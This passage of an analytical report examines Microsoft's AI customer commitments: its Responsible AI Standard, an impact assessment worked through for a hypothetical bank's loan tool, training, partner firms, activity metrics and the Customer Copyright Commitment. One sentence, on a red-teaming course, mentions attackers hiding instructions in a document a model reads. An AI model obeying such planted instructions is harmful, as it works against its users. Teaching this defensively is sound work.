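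The passage doesn't withdraw the 2023 proposal. Microsoft now does voluntarily some of what a licence would have required, though no agency can refuse it permission. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025, it checks advanced models for dangerous capabilities and engages outside evaluators. Microsoft also now develops its own general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, and would need a licence for any that crossed the proposal's threshold. The newer agenda of common standards is probably closer to customers' day-to-day needs, and it carries less risk of limiting their choice of supplier.

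## Shared documents, training, advisers, partners and the copyright promise

Under the first and third commitments, Microsoft shares its expertise with customers through documents, training, advisers and partner firms. Anyone can download the documents, so outsiders can inspect at least part of what Microsoft shares.

### The documents

The main document is the Responsible AI Standard. Its second version, from June 2022, sets 17 goals for Microsoft's own teams under six principles, such as fairness and accountability, and lists what a team must do to reach each goal. One fairness goal covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in areas like finance. A team building such a system must identify the demographic groups the system could affect, measure how results differ between them, and try to narrow the gaps. If the invented bank followed this rule, it would find the gap between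 men and women that KY3C misses.

Teams use the impact assessment template to record what their AI system is for and whom it could harm, and the guide explains how to answer the questions. Microsoft writes Transparency Notes for customers, in a fixed format that covers capabilities, limitations and intended uses. It requires one for each "platform service", meaning a service on which customers build their own applications. For finished products like its Copilots, it publishes a list of frequently asked questions.

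Little of this was new in June 2023. Microsoft had released the Standard publicly in 2022, the template and guide date from the month of that release, and the first Transparency Notes appeared in 2019. Microsoft was therefore largely promising to keep publishing key documents. That still has some value, because old documents become less useful as the technology changes.

In the version of the Standard described in its 2026 report, Microsoft added a chapter for deployers, with rules for its own use of AI applications made by others. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is in much the same position, so this chapter may be more useful to it than anything in the 2022 version.

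In 2025, Microsoft said its transparency documents would begin to set out which responsibilities belong to Microsoft, which to the customer and which to the end user.

### Using the template on one system

The template has five parts. The bank could fill them in for its loan tool roughly like this:

1. Project overview. The bank describes what the tool does, who will use it and where. The tool summarises loan applications and recommends approval or refusal to loan officers.
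2. Intended uses. For each use, the bank asks whether the tool suits the task, whom it affects, and how each group could gain or lose. Applicants might get a faster answer, or lose a loan because the model invented a debt.
3. Adverse impact. The bank lists the tool's known limitations, the uses it will not allow, and the likely results of failure or misuse. It also checks whether the use is "sensitive". Microsoft has three tests for this: a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, or a restriction of human rights. A loan decision easily meets the first.
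4. Data requirements. The bank records what data it needs and whether the data it already has is suitable. Its old loan decisions may themselves have been biased, which would make them a poor standard for judging the tool.
5. Summary of impact. The bank matches each harm with a way to reduce it, notes which goals of the Standard apply, and gets the assessment signed off.

This is a sensible exercise, and it requires only staff time from the bank. But at Microsoft the form starts a review process, which customers can't get by downloading the form. When a Microsoft project meets one of the three tests, specialists from outside the project team review it and can set extra requirements.

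The 2025 report describes one example in detail, Smart Impression, a Microsoft tool for radiologists that drafts the summary at the end of a scan report. The reviewers worried mainly that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. Microsoft therefore kept the feature off by default and made the radiologist approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports in a private trial. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Those figures show that radiologists found the drafts acceptable, but they don't quite show that the drafts were right, since a tired radiologist can approve a bad summary.

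A bank that has only the template has no such reviewers. Unless it gives someone outside the project the power to delay or stop the tool, the people who want to launch the tool will be assessing their own work. Advisers and partner firms could help most at this point.

### Training

In June 2023, Microsoft promised to share "key parts of the curriculum" it uses to train its employees. It has since released a lot of training material, but it's hard to tell how much of it comes from that curriculum. The 2025 report describes the employee courses, which vary by role and technical skill, separately from the public material. The public material includes general AI courses and the *AI Literacy Starting Guide* of January 2025, which has training materials for vendors and customers at different levels.

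AI Red Teaming 101, a free ten-episode course from August 2025, may be the closest match to the promise. Microsoft's AI Red Team made it for security professionals and developers. It explains, for example, how an attacker can hide instructions in a document that a model will read. That would help the engineers who build the bank's tool, but not the compliance officer who has to decide whether the bank may lawfully use it.

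In its 2026 report, Microsoft says its responsible AI training and "knowledge-sharing programs" reached more than 20,000 people in a year. That total combines engineers, policymakers and customers, so it doesn't show how many were customers.

### The advisers

Cook promised expert advice under both the first and third commitments, but Microsoft did not say in the post whether the same experts would provide both.

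Microsoft has published little about either group. The page on the customer commitments in its 2024 report mentions neither. The 2025 report mentions the "hundreds of meetings and events" and some of the resulting materials, such as answers to common questions about data privacy and advice for lawyers on writing prompts. Microsoft staff were evidently talking to customers' lawyers, but the passage doesn't give the number of advisers, list the regions they cover or explain how customers can reach them.

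The 2026 report gives more precise figures for technical staff. Microsoft trained more than 150 "Global Black Belts", specialists who help large customers with difficult technical problems, to deal with AI security. It also strengthened the group that builds custom AI systems for customers, which submitted about 30% of the sensitive uses that Microsoft reviewed in the year to June 2026. A customer who commissions such a system therefore gets some of the expert review that the template alone can't provide. However, this review comes with a development project, whereas Cook had offered legal experts to customers in general.

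Microsoft could have kept the promise without hiring anyone, by having some of Cook's existing legal staff take on questions about AI. It could fairly call them a dedicated team, and they might give customers good advice, but nobody outside the company could tell how much had changed.

### The partner firms

When Microsoft launched its partner program with PwC and EY, it said that many of its partners already had practices that helped customers evaluate, test and adopt AI. The program was meant to make this expertise available to "mutual customers". By May 2024, it was called the Responsible AI Partner program and had 11 members. Microsoft gives no newer number in the 2025 report's passage on the commitments or in the 2026 report's chapter on helping customers.

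A partner firm can examine the bank's own AI application, which Microsoft didn't offer to do itself. It could run old loan applications through the tool, compare the results for men and women, and tell the board what it found. This is the closest thing in the June announcement to assurance in the accountants' sense.

The bank would presumably have to pay for it, since Cook did not offer to cover partners' fees. It would also have to consider that a consultancy that earns money by helping companies adopt Microsoft's AI has some reason not to conclude that a customer should do without it. With large accounting firms, rules on auditors' independence may also prevent a bank from hiring its own auditor to help design its systems. The partners' advice can still be good, and a bank can reduce conflicts of interest by having one firm help build the tool and another test it.

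### What Microsoft counts

The reports contain several totals for what Microsoft has given customers. The table compares the reports of May 2024 and 2025.

| Output | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Notes since 2019 | 33 | 40 |
| Responsible AI tools | 30 | 30 |
| Features in those tools | More than 100 | More than 155 |
| Firms in the partner program | 11 | No figure with the commitments |
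| Meetings and events with customers | No figure with the commitments | "Hundreds" since the launch |

All of these figures measure activity. A customer could attend ten meetings, read all 40 Transparency Notes and still run an unlawful lending tool. The number of features is an especially weak measure because Microsoft decides what counts as a feature. That number grew by half while the number of tools stayed the same.

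Some of the tools still suit the bank's problem well. The Responsible AI Toolbox, which is free and open source, includes fairness analysis and can show how a model's prediction would change if the facts of a case were different. In 2024, Microsoft reported more than 4,700 downloads a month. Other tools, such as Azure AI Content Safety, which filters harmful text and images, are products that Microsoft sells, so this part of the help is also a way to sell them.

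The 2025 report names one customer, the South Australian education department, which used Azure AI Content Safety in EdChat, a chatbot for schools. The department tested EdChat for eight weeks with about 1,500 students and 150 teachers at eight secondary schools, and about 20% of the students actively used it. Microsoft writes that the trial confirmed the department's confidence in the safety measures, but doesn't report how many harmful answers the filter blocked or missed, which another school would want to know.

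As evidence of results across many organisations, Microsoft cites a survey by the research firm IDC. More than 75% of respondents who used responsible AI tools to manage risk said the tools had helped with matters such as privacy, customer experience and reputation. This is slightly better evidence than a count of features because it comes from users. But the survey carries Microsoft's name, the respondents were judging their own success, and a tool can improve a company's reputation without making its AI lawful. It would be more useful to know how many customers completed an impact assessment with Microsoft's help, and how many changed or dropped a system because of it.

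### The Customer Copyright Commitment

On 7 September 2023, three months after Cook's post, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilots against copyright lawsuits over what the Copilots produce. Generative AI models are trained on enormous amounts of text, images and code, much of it under copyright, and sometimes produce something very close to a work in their training data. If a company publishes the result, the work's owner may sue. In November 2023, Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI Service.

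Suppose the bank's marketing department uses Copilot to write a brochure, and a financial journalist sues because two paragraphs closely match one of her columns. In its 2024 report, Microsoft says it will defend the customer and pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer met "basic conditions". These include using the guardrails and content filters that Microsoft requires and not trying to generate infringing content.

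The conditions are stricter for customers that build their own applications. When Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, it required these customers to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test whether the application reproduced other people's work, and keep the results in case of a claim. These rules reduce Microsoft's financial risk and make infringement less likely.

Some of the conditions leave room for dispute. For example, it is unclear whether an employee who asks for an illustration in the style of a living artist is attempting to infringe. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, but the picture may resemble a particular work, and the artist's lawyer would then cite the prompt. Microsoft also lets approved customers change the content filters in Azure OpenAI more freely than others can, but these customers would need to make sure that their settings still met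 the conditions for protection.

Microsoft's own summaries also differ on what the promise covers. In 2024, Microsoft referred to lawsuits over the use of its AI services "or the outputs they generate". In 2025, it referred only to claims that arise from "output content". Only the 2024 wording seems to cover a claim that using the model was an infringement, whatever the output. Microsoft may just have been writing more briefly in 2025, and in a lawsuit the contract would matter, not the summary. A customer should therefore ask for the current contract terms and check which products they cover.

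In 2024, Microsoft also extended the promise to its resellers, the firms through which many customers buy its software. Resellers can now tell those customers that they have the same protection as a customer who buys a qualifying Copilot product directly. Microsoft says it did this after questions and feedback from partners.

Despite these doubts, the copyright promise is much firmer than the June promises, which offered customers nothing if Microsoft broke them. It has a clear trigger (a lawsuit), a defined remedy, and conditions that the two sides can dispute in court.

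Part of this difference is justified. Copyright risk comes largely from the model and its filters, which Microsoft can test once and improve for everybody, while the risk of unlawful lending depends on what each bank does. Microsoft would take on nearly unlimited liability if it promised to pay for every customer's discrimination. But as a result, its firmest promise covers a risk that hardly matters for the loan tool.

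### How Microsoft's use of the names changed

Microsoft gradually extended the name of its earlier promises to the copyright promise. Its 2024 report lists the copyright promise under "AI Customer Commitments", after the AI Assurance Program, the customer councils and the partner program. A timeline in the same report includes the copyright promise and the Blueprint among the events of 2023 but omits the June announcement.

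In its 2025 report, Microsoft dates the commitments from the copyright promise and cites the September post, not Cook's, in a footnote. The name "AI Assurance Program" does not appear in the report, although Microsoft still describes related work, such as helping customers understand the EU AI Act. A reader who started with this report would think of the AI Customer Commitments as copyright protection plus some advice.

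The 2026 report's chapter on developers and customers doesn't mention the AI Customer Commitments or the AI Assurance Program by name. It deals mostly with certifications, training and technical controls for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Much of this work would have fitted under the 2023 headings, but if a customer asks for help from the "AI Assurance Program" today, Microsoft's staff may well not recognize the name.

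The word "assurance" is still used, but in a sense closer to the one accountants give it. In 2026, Microsoft reported that it had joined, as a founding member, the Appia Foundation, a group of companies working on common ways to assess AI systems. Microsoft also supports MLCommons, an engineering consortium that has its own assurance program and plans to turn test results into reliability labels. With these labels, the bank could compare models without relying only on their suppliers' descriptions, though it would still have to test its own loan tool.
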